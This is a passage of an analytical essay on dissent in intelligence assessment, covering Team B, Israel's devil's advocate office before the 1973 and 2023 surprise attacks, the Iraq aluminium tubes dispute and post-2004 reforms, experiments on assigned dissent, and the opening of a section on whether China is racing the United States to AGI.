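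Wallop replied that nobody can judge the quality of two estimates without asking which is more accurate. This is a fair criticism of the committee, and its praise for the technical panels doesn't show that the panels were right either. Moynihan defended the selection of Team B's members. He argued that if the aim was to learn why the estimates had been too low, it made sense to pick people who had always thought they were too low, just as a review of the missile gap in 1962 should have used people who had doubted the gap.

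Moynihan's example works because by 1962 everyone knew which way the error had gone. In 1976 people knew this about the forecasts of the 1960s, but not about the current estimate, which the panel was supposed to test. Picking critics for their view of the answer works only if the board that picks them is already right about the answer.

The choice of members also affects how much anyone can learn from a panel's verdict. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Soviet aims are worse than the estimates say. He expects a panel of known hawks to report that they are worse with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.85 if it is false. When the panel does so, by Bayes' rule his figure should rise only to about 43 per cent. The same report from a mixed panel, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, would have raised it to 64 per cent. The hawks may still have found facts or arguments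 that should move him further, but he has to check these himself, which newspaper readers who saw only the leaked conclusions could not do.

Solarium's teams were one-sided too. The differences lay in the arrangements around them.

| | Project Solarium | Team B's objectives panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the critics | Officials working for the president, who approved the list | The CIA director's representatives, with members of the advisory board |
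| Views represented | Three competing strategies | One view, that the threat was greater |
| The task | Make the best case for an assigned strategy | See whether the data supported a more threatening picture |
| Who heard the result | The president and his council, at one sitting | The CIA director and the board, then the press |

Eisenhower had not committed himself to any of Solarium's three cases, and he heard each one alongside the others. By contrast, the board that received Team B's work had proposed the exercise because it already thought the estimates were too low, and had then helped choose the members. In the CIA's *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, the panel addresses its proposals for reforming the estimates to the board's chairman. Solarium also had an easier task, because a president can settle an argument about strategy by making a decision, but not an argument about what a rival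 intends.

The Senate committee wanted future panels to be broadly representative. But a representative panel may compromise on the same cautious wording as the agencies, which Wallop thought was the original problem. He preferred separate teams that each made the best case the evidence allowed, which is close to what Eisenhower had done. In 1976 that would have required at least one more team, to argue that the estimates overstated the Soviet threat, and the board did not ask for one.

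## Israel's devil's advocate office, from 1973 to 2023

Israel's devil's advocate office was permanent, unlike Team B, which disbanded after a few months. Israeli military intelligence set it up to argue against its own assessments after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on 6 October 1973. The office was still operating fifty years later, when Hamas attacked from Gaza.

### The conception

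Military intelligence thought war unlikely in 1973 because of reasoning that Israelis later called "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise attack, identified the conception's two main premises, the first and fourth steps below.

1. Egypt will not go to war until it can bomb deep inside Israel, above all the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
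2. Egypt does not yet have the aircraft to do this.
3. Egypt will therefore not attack.
4. Syria will launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.
5. Neither country will therefore attack.

The first premise was wrong because President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had decided on a limited attack across the Suez Canal, in which anti-aircraft missiles could protect his troops without a stronger air force. The analysts had inferred Egypt's intentions from its capabilities, using their own idea of what an attacker would need. Because they were looking only at aircraft, no number of troops at the canal could count as evidence against their conclusion.

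In early October 1973, the Egyptian and Syrian forces facing Israel were larger than ever before. Analysts explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones, which had ended without a war. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* reports that Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, gave his superior papers on Egypt's war preparations on 1 and 3 October. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, which draws on the commission's declassified records, reports that another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

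On 5 October, military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. At about 4.30 the next morning, its director, Major General Eliyahu Zeira, reported that war would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00, before Israel could mobilise its reserves in an orderly way. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014).

Zeira had also assured the army that he could always give enough warning of an all-out attack. The commission found no grounds for such a promise. The army had relied on his assurance so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular forces alone.

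### What the commission changed

The commission recommended removing the chief of staff, David Elazar, as well as Zeira and his head of research, Brigadier General Arye Shalev. Shalev had testified that he was prepared to reassess the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had followed his generals' advice, and praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the last morning before the war.

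Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* disputes this account. It argues that documents from the time disprove the claim that the conception explains the surprise, and that one commissioner, Yigael Yadin, sounded out Meir's confidants about a cabinet post hours before he agreed to serve. Yadin's conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust the commission's leniency towards ministers, but a weaker reason to doubt what it found in the analysts' own papers. The article also says that once the war had begun, Meir's government expected to stop both Arab armies quickly and gain ground, so ministers as well as analysts had underrated what those armies could do.

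The commission's main institutional complaint was that only one body in the country assessed intelligence, so ministers had nothing to compare its judgment with. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the changes that followed. The army told its regional commands to produce assessments that competed with those of military intelligence. The Mossad (the foreign intelligence service), the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) and the foreign ministry each formed their own analysis departments. Another proposal, for an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, had little effect because the three intelligence agencies opposed it and prime ministers did not want anyone between themselves and the agencies.

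The rival units never became the equals of military intelligence, which in Kuperwasser's view remained the only body able to provide a complete picture. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute, Hanauer and Connell (2024) found that the Mossad and the Shin Bet provided little analysis of emerging threats from Gaza before October 2023. Several Israeli agencies could have contradicted military intelligence about Hamas, but they mostly left the subject to it.

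### How the office works

Israelis call the internal review office the devil's advocate, or Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Kuperwasser headed the Research Division, whose work the office criticises, until June 2006. By his account, the office employs very experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking, and analysts respect them. The officers write papers against the division's assessments and send them directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely.

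Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with their own department. Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not hold this against anyone, but that analysts seldom do it. He suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their views. Fear of annoying a superior would also explain it, and Kuperwasser, as a former head of the division, is not the best person to judge that.

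In *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a history from the army's own publishing house, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) report that many people, including heads of research bodies, doubt the office's value. The former heads and staff of the office whom they thank include colonels, a lieutenant colonel and a major, while brigadier generals have headed the Research Division. The devil's advocates therefore seem to have been junior to the people they criticised.

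INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), Kobi Michael's review of the book for an Israeli research institute, gives more of its findings. The office worked best when the director of military intelligence trusted its head. It was far smaller than the organisation it reviewed and did not always know the details of a subject. Assessments were often too vague to challenge, because they ran several arguments together or did not make clear how confident the researchers were in them. Open confrontation also damaged relations with the researchers, and critics they avoided learned less about what was going on. The Mossad and the Shin Bet tried similar bodies without success. Tamir Hayman, as director of military intelligence, later decided to make the office a civilian body, though press reports from 2023 still call its head an officer.

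### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, broke through the Israeli border on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting and that it could not carry out a large attack. Hanauer and Connell write that officials dismissed Hamas's military activity as aspirational or just for show. As with the conception of 1973, Israel underrated both its rival's willingness and its rival's ability to attack.

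Wyss (2024) points out in *The October 7 Attack* that early reports that Israel had received no warning were wrong. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays an Israeli television report on the review office's warnings. According to that report, the head of the office, whom it does not name, wrote papers on 21 and 26 September arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He made the same case at a strategy session on 26 September and the next day at a meeting attended by the director of military intelligence.

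This account relies entirely on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, when everyone in military intelligence had reason to show that they had seen the attack coming. But he also wrote that the papers had gone to all the military and political decision-makers, so many people could have contradicted him. The passages quoted from his letter predict a confrontation but do not mention an invasion, which would have required quite different preparations from another round of rocket fire.

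Others focused on what Hamas could do. In late September or early October, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed senior officers that Hamas had practised its invasion plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Hanauer and Connell, who take this from the Israeli press, also quote a lieutenant colonel's reply to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Lawfare, women soldiers watching the Gaza border had reported suspicious activity over the previous year.

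### What official inquiries have found

The Agranat Commission reported less than six months after the 1973 war began. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reported on the third anniversary of the Hamas attack that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government resisted one, at first arguing that the war had to end first. Netanyahu later proposed a body based on broad national consensus, which the opposition rejected. The only inquiries held were the army's own.

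| Inquiry | Position by October 2026 | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Army's internal review | Published in February 2025 | The army had not considered a surprise attack on this scale and believed that it had deterred Hamas |
| Expert committee appointed by the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir | Report released | Units held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", but the army did not raise its readiness |
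| Panel under Roni Numa, a retired general, on the Hamas invasion plan | Still at work in July 2026 | Preliminary: officers had the information and misread it |
| State commission | Not established | None |

The army's review found that commanders had repeated the error of 1973 by trusting intelligence to warn them before any attack, according to TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe*, which cites Israeli Army Radio. Commanders had also relied too heavily on the border barrier and kept too few troops near Gaza. The expert committee's report called the failure "long-standing, systemic, and organisational", according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*.

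Numa's panel is studying how the army handled the plan, which Israeli intelligence code-named "Jericho Wall". It cannot investigate politicians, although ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Netanyahu heard about the plan in 2018. The panel's preliminary findings are known only through the press. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan, reports that Israel began receiving information about a plan to break through the Gaza defences in 2016 and 2017, and received an updated version in 2022. The belief that Israel had deterred Hamas survived under three chiefs of staff. In a recording translated by Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa said that "we failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas".

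### Heard but not heeded

If the officer's letter is accurate, he put his case in person to the director of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, and so had the access that the reformers of 1974 wanted a critic to have. Haliva was not hostile to the office either, since Sternberg and colleagues thank him for supporting their book.

The office's role as devil's advocate may have been part of the problem. Everyone knew that it existed to disagree, so they could learn little from the mere fact that it did. The officer seems, from his letter, to have believed his warning, but his readers could easily have taken it for the routine dissent his job required.

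False alarms make this worse. Suppose the office writes one warning a month and a surprise like that of 1973 comes once in ten years. Even if the office foresees it, 119 of its 120 warnings will be wrong, and a leader who ignores them all will nearly always be right. If the warnings are equally convincing, a precaution is worth taking on each only if its burden is less than 1/120 of the harm it would prevent. Calling up the reserves every month would be too great a burden, but extra patrols or a closer search for evidence might not be. The Agranat Commission criticised Zeira for not taking extra steps to gather information in 1973. It also thought that Elazar should have recommended extensive mobilisation on 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear, because by then he had much more evidence than one critic's opinion.

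Leaders also shared the premise that the office was challenging. In September 2023 the office argued that Hamas wanted a confrontation, while the sergeant argued that Hamas could carry out an invasion. Someone who believed Hamas was weak could accept the office's warning but expect rockets rather than an invasion, and someone who believed Hamas wanted calm could accept the sergeant's warning but dismiss the training as a show. The two warnings were much more alarming together, and a review office is well placed to combine them, provided that it sees the sergeant's email.

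Awareness of the 1973 failure did not prevent another in 2023. Two weeks before the 2023 attack, the commander of Unit 8200 wrote to his staff that the error of 1973 could recur, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). He asked them to be more vigilant, but vigilance does little when people look harder for the attack they already expect.

Hanauer and Connell blame the culture of military intelligence, which they describe as so hierarchical that officials stifled dissent, especially from women. In 2007, Kuperwasser had described the same organisation as one that expected people to disagree openly. Both could be right about different ranks, because having an office authorised to dissent does not make it safer for a sergeant to contradict a lieutenant colonel. The office may even let senior officers feel that dissent is someone else's responsibility.

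### Successes that are hard to see

The office's defenders can reply that only its failures become public. When a critic persuades analysts to change an assessment, the new wording goes out under the analysts' names, and if the army then prevents an attack, there is no surprise to investigate. A dissent becomes famous when people ignore it, as in 2006, when a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli warship off Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon. The devil's advocate had argued from intelligence reports that it did, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*.

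Sternberg and colleagues go further and say that the office should not be judged by how often it is right. They see its purpose as making researchers compete over what the evidence means and state their assumptions more clearly. This is a reasonable aim, since a critic who must argue the contrary case will usually be wrong when the main assessment is right. But judging the office this way could also excuse it if it never changes anybody's mind. Michael takes the office's survival for five decades as a sign of how necessary it is, although an office can also survive because it is cheap and easy to ignore. A better test would be to compare its papers with the assessments that followed and see whether analysts reworded a claim, lowered their confidence or looked for a missing fact.

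## Iraq's missing weapons, the reforms that followed, and whether such methods work

Israel had an office whose job was to contradict its analysts, but nobody had that job in the American intelligence agencies when they judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), notes that the agencies used no red teams or devil's advocates and wrote no papers offering a different explanation of what Iraq was doing. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

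The agencies did argue with one another, and bitterly, about a shipment of aluminium tubes.

### The aluminium tubes

At the start of 2001 the agencies agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear programme, according to The New York Times. Then they learned that Iraq planned to buy a large quantity of high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. The tubes might have been meant as rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside which a gas centrifuge enriches uranium, or as casings for the 81-millimetre rockets that Iraq's army used.

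In the October 2002 NIE, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was restarting its enrichment work. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) pressed this view hardest. The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets.

They were right, and the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) argues that the other agencies should have known it. The commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, considered the dispute largely technical and the important facts "known or knowable".

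| Feature of the tubes | Why it seemed to point to centrifuges | What counted against this |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | CIA and DIA thought it suggested nuclear use | Fourteen other countries had used it in rockets, and so had Iraq |
| Wall thickness | Army analysts thought the walls too thick for a rocket | Iraq's own rockets had walls of the same thickness in 1996 |
| Exact manufacturing limits | They seemed excessive for a rocket | They were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
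| Price of up to $17.50 each | It seemed high, and so a sign of priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for less exact tubes |
| Diameter | It was close to that of some early centrifuges | Iraq's pre-1991 prototype could do four to five times as much enrichment |

The Energy Department had published the dimensions of Iraq's rocket tubes in an August 2001 report. The two main rocket analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose opinion on conventional weapons carried most weight, said they had never received the report and did not know the dimensions. Iraq had copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications for comparison. The CIA refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

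The CIA had a better case on whether the tubes could work as rotors. Government scientists at Oak Ridge found that they could, though not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and the Energy Department thought it very unlikely that anyone would choose such a design. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that old designs with aluminium rotors were the only ones it had built without extensive foreign help. This was a reasonable argument that Iraq could use the tubes for enrichment, but as Jervis observes, people in the debate kept moving from that claim to the much stronger one that Iraq had bought them for that purpose.

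Testing the tubes left each side more convinced of its own view. A CIA contractor reportedly spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and the NIE cited this as a rough sign that the tubes were suitable. Further tests in January 2003 seemed to show that they were too weak. The CIA questioned the contractors' method, and the contractors sent corrected data, which the CIA read as a success at 90,000 revolutions. The Energy Department didn't believe the correction.

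Anyone who believed in the nuclear programme could also explain the rockets away. The Army's analysts called Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets "a poorly disguised cover story". As with Team B's argument about submarine detection, no evidence could now count against the theory. The analysts had some excuse. Before the 1991 Gulf War they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work, partly because Iraq deceived them, and their determination not to be fooled again led them to overestimate it this time.

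### How the dissent reached the president

The CIA analyst who first examined the tubes had worked in the enrichment industry and decided at once that they were for centrifuges. His superiors put this in the president's daily briefing before other agencies had studied the evidence, which made it awkward for the CIA to change its position. An interagency group was supposed to settle such questions, but it never ruled on the tubes because the CIA and the Energy Department had been quarrelling about centrifuges for a decade or more. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and was also responsible for resolving disputes between agencies, apparently did not know about this one until the agencies were drafting the NIE.

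The agencies produced the 92-page document in less than three weeks, according to an E-International Relations review of a book by the former intelligence official Thomas Fingar. According to National Journal (2006), they noted even in the one-page summary for the president that the Energy and State departments disagreed about the tubes. The CIA also told senior officials that the agencies were divided, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story.

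The Energy Department weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq had a nuclear programme even though it rejected the main evidence for one. It cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of former nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites and a report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission called this position "rather dubious", since the rest of the evidence was thin and the agencies later traced the uranium report to forged documents. The commission's report, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), suggests a motive. One analyst said that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq had restarted its programme. Jervis offers a more innocent explanation, that a technical fault had kept the CIA's cable discrediting the uranium story from reaching the department's analysts. Either way, someone who read only the NIE's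 main conclusion would have found America's centrifuge experts on the side of the majority.

Only the State Department's bureau disagreed with the conclusion itself. The bureau acknowledged that Iraq might be pursuing nuclear weapons but considered the available evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment", according to the text reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment.

### Why Saddam Hussein stayed ambiguous

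Saddam Hussein could have helped his case by cooperating fully with United Nations inspectors, and his failure to do so convinced many people that he was hiding weapons. Jervis explains this using two studies from after the war, the Duelfer Report and one by Kevin Woods and his colleagues. Saddam wanted his domestic opponents and Iran, which Iraq had fought for eight years, to believe he still had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He also wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which meant persuading it that he had none. He seems to have hoped to end the sanctions first and then rebuild the weapons programmes.

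Saddam Hussein did not think he would lose his country over the bluff. By late 2002, according to these studies, he had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack because it already had the military presence it wanted in the region. After the war, he told an interrogator that he had not considered the United States an enemy.

Lesser fears made Iraq look even guiltier. Saddam worried that inspectors would help the Americans find and kill him. His officials did not want to hand over records of the chemical weapons used against Iran because they feared lawsuits. Scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him. The tubes were oddly precise because engineers had tightened the specifications to compensate for the rockets' inaccuracy. A more direct fix would have meant quarrelling with the Saddam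 crony who ran the rocket programme.

American analysts had tried to see the world as Saddam did. They were right that he had strong reasons to want such weapons, but they assumed he saw the United States as his main enemy. If he had, he would probably not have risked an American invasion to impress Iran. Khrushchev's missile bluff, by contrast, was aimed at the United States, which believed it. Jervis admits that Saddam's priorities are hard to understand even now. Some of the evidence for them also comes from prisoners talking to their captors, so this explanation may make the regime seem more coherent than it was.

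### Would better analysis have found the truth?

Jervis strongly criticizes the analysts' methods, but he thinks better ones would have made them less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different conclusion. Saddam had pursued nuclear weapons before and had used chemical ones. He had money, technicians and a smuggling network, and no apparent reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. Other governments had different evidence and reached the same general view, though perhaps with less confidence. Jervis argues that the evidence was strong enough to win a civil suit, but the agencies wrote as if it could secure a criminal conviction.

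Jervis also doubts that a red team would have changed the judgement. The commission complained that the agencies had not even considered that Saddam might have ended his programmes. But neither the war's opponents nor analysts in the Arab world had proposed anything close to the explanation Jervis now accepts. He thinks few people would have believed it.

The agencies could have discounted most of their evidence without reversing their conclusion. From Iraq's history alone, an analyst might put the chance of an active nuclear programme at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If he thinks Iraq four times as likely to buy such tubes with a programme as without one, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If he then learns that the tubes fit Iraq's rockets exactly and gives them no weight, he corrects a serious error but returns to 80 per cent, and still believes that Iraq probably has a programme.

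Our analyst should also take into account that the agencies had intensified their search for Iraqi weapons and found very little. In one memo, the CIA treated "years of fruitless searches" for biological weapons units as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. If an active nuclear programme had an even chance of escaping the searches, their failure would lower the analyst's figure from 80 to 67 per cent. If it had only a one-in-five chance, the figure would drop to 44 per cent, and he would have to change his answer.

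Jervis's conclusion therefore depends on how good the searches were. In October 2002 they were poor, because UN inspectors had been absent since 1998 and the Americans had few informants. The inspectors returned that autumn, and the International Atomic Energy Agency soon agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets. By the invasion in March 2003, there was less reason to think that the inspectors had been looking in the wrong places, so the conclusion is harder to defend for that date, at least for nuclear weapons.

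The CIA's way of collecting evidence made such reasoning difficult. In early 2002 it told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons programmes, which encouraged them to report whatever seemed to confirm that the programmes existed. British intelligence had been more careful in the Second World War. When it heard of a possible new German weapon, it questioned other agents in neutral terms to avoid revealing what it expected. Analysts in 2002 might also have asked what else a nuclear programme would need; Iraq showed no sign of seeking the other centrifuge parts.

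The Carnegie Endowment raised a different objection to blaming the agencies' methods. The same agencies, with the same managers and habits, had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001, and became much more certain only in 2002. The tubes cannot fully explain this change, because the agencies had known about them since early 2001. Political pressure might explain it, but the commission found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and Jervis came to agree with the official inquiries, contrary to his first impression. The CIA also rejected the administration's claim that Iraq worked closely with al-Qaeda, which mattered to the case for war. This shows that analysts could resist pressure when they found a claim implausible, but it is weaker evidence about claims they already half believed, which they could have stopped questioning without being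 told to.

### What the reforms require

The commission made 74 recommendations and advised the president to accept no important assessment without asking how the agencies had reached it and "what alternatives might also be true". This is sensible, but Secretary of State Colin Powell had spent several days closely questioning intelligence officials before presenting the case against Iraq to the UN in February 2003, and his speech was still almost entirely wrong. Jervis suspects this was partly because Powell had to throw so many wild accusations out of the draft he received from the vice president's office that the remaining claims looked sound.

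In the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, Congress had already created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies, so that the head of the CIA would no longer judge disputes involving the CIA. Jervis thinks the dissents on the tubes would have had a better hearing under this arrangement.

Section 1017 of the act covers alternative analysis, which means structured methods of testing a judgement against other explanations. It gave the director 180 days to set up a process and assign a person or office to ensure that the agencies conduct such analysis "as appropriate". The director also had to report to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 270 days. The section does not define when alternative analysis is appropriate, and it does not require anyone outside the team that made the original judgement to carry it out, or the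 president to see the result. An agency could comply by asking the analysts who wrote an estimate to add a page on other possibilities.

Section 1019 is stricter about independence. It requires the director to appoint someone to review finished intelligence regularly, and this reviewer may not take part in writing any specific product. The reviews should check whether analysts used all the available sources, expressed their uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and included alternative explanations where appropriate. An honest review by these standards would have faulted the tubes judgement on several counts. But these reviews cover finished work, so the warning could easily have come after the decision. Under section 1020, analysts in the director's office can take complaints of bias or political pressure to a designated official, who may open an inquiry.

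A British inquiry, the Butler review of July 2004, found that ministers and officials assumed "likely" and "probable" expressed different degrees of confidence, when intelligence staff had been using the words interchangeably. No red team would have solved this problem. American estimates now explain what such terms mean. Jervis points out that both countries have been trying for years to convey confidence reliably, and have abandoned several schemes. If the main benefit of better analysis is to lower confidence, as he believes, readers miss that benefit when they cannot tell that the confidence has changed.

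### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have tested whether disagreement improves decisions, and whether it has to be sincere. Charlan Nemeth describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case with what appeared to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In one version the third agreed too. In the others he argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and he used the same words in both cases. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and noted which were the participants' own and which repeated what others had said.

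*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) cites an earlier comparison of sincere dissent and devil's advocacy, which found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The 2001 study measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Participants either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it differed from his assigned position, or knew that it matched. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of devil's advocacy.

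The last comparison is the most awkward for governments. Jervis had suspected that devil's advocates would do better if they believed what they were saying, but this experiment suggests that belief is not enough. People seem to discount an argument once they know that someone was assigned to make it, even when they know he believes it. The head of the Israeli office may have had this problem in September 2023.

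An assigned critic can still be useful. Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned critics with sincere ones, but an agency that lacks sincere dissenters has to choose between an assigned critic and none. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* summarises more than 20 years of research on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. It reports that both techniques improved group performance compared with relying on expert advice without built-in conflict.

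Real and assigned dissent may also work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment on the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. The researchers asked people individually how they would divide money between two options, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups also had an assigned devil's advocate. Over several rounds, the tendency to persist fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. In 2002 the agencies had plenty of real disagreement about the tubes but no procedure that forced the two sides to answer each other.

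A critic can be useful even when wrong. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) describes problems in which each member of a group holds different facts, and the group can find the correct answer only by combining them. Groups whose members agreed beforehand hardly ever found it. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even when every member started with a wrong answer, mostly because they discussed the problem more intensively. They did better still when someone favoured the right answer from the start.

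The dispute over the tubes closely resembled these problems. The Energy Department knew the dimensions of Iraq's rockets but the Army's analysts did not, and a proper argument between them would probably have brought this out. More discussion could not have revealed Saddam's reasons for bluffing, however, because no agency knew them.

### From the laboratory to a crisis

Nemeth's work examined the thoughts and solutions that dissent prompts, and the 2009 study measured willingness to abandon a failing choice. Only the hidden-profile study measured whether people got the right answer, and by design its group members had between them all the facts they needed to find it. Intelligence analysts seldom know whether they have enough facts. None of these results shows that dissent makes people's stated confidence more accurate, the improvement Jervis thought possible in the case of Iraq.

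People with experience of real decisions might respond differently. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) partly tested this by following fast-rising middle managers, rather than students, over time. But managers in a laboratory have little to lose. The CIA's analysts had already told the president what the tubes were for, and changing their minds would have been embarrassing.

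In most of these studies, the people who heard the dissent also made the decision, whereas a president usually reads a summary of an argument that other people have had. He may also not want that summary to be inconclusive. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a review of Jervis's book, explains that presidents need intelligence to help sell their policies, and need to believe for their own peace of mind that one policy is clearly better than the others. Lyndon Johnson did not welcome the CIA's conclusion that other countries would not fall to communism even if South Vietnam did, because his Vietnam policy assumed that they would. A critic who persuades analysts to be less certain may leave the president with an estimate that is easier to ignore.

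## The United States and China: is the rival racing to AGI?

American politicians and executives often say that China is racing the United States to AGI. This claim is harder to test than the one about Iraq's weapons because it combines three questions: how close Chinese models are to the best American ones, what the Chinese state is trying to do, and what Chinese companies are trying to do. The state and the companies may have different goals, since a company can aim for AGI without its government funding a rapid push to build it. Even if Chinese models are close behind, that doesn't show that China is trying to overtake the United States.

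### How close the Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one capability score, then calculates how much earlier an American model reached the same score as each leading Chinese model. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. President Donald Trump claimed a longer lead in September 2026, telling reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

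Test scores cover only the models that outsiders can use. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in 2026 for fear that hackers would exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The gap between the two countries' best models may therefore be wider than the gap between their released ones, unless Chinese companies are holding back as much. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If Chinese developers have kept close partly by copying, the lag shows that they can follow American developers, which is easier than leading.

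The size of the lag is also weak evidence of whether Chinese developers are catching up. Suppose they are seven months behind. If they advance at the American pace, they stay seven months behind. If they make 1.25 months' worth of American progress every month, they close the gap by a quarter of a month each month and catch up after 28 months. An average lag over several years is consistent with either case, so the trend matters more.

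China's clearest weakness is chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence. A state that wanted AGI as soon as possible would presumably buy the best chips on offer, so the low orders fit better with a state that puts independence from American suppliers first. But a state that expected a long race might also refuse to rely on its rival. Chinese companies have also been able to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that same month.

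### What the Chinese state has said it wants

American fears of losing an AI race date from July 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan for the AI industry. The plan's best-known goal is for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely points out that the purpose of this goal was economic growth and innovation, and that the plan's target of a 1 trillion yuan industry by 2030 suggests normal growth, not the upheaval AGI would bring.

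China seems to have passed that target already. In December 2026 the industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $179 billion, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). The target and the ministry's figure may not count the same companies. If they do, the 2017 target was a poor guide to how far China would go, and Lovely relied on it too much. But 6,600 companies selling AI to factories and consumers are not evidence of an AGI project.

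The most prominent official version of the race claim came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending the programme. Elsewhere, the report described China's wish to lead in AI and to withstand American attempts to contain it.

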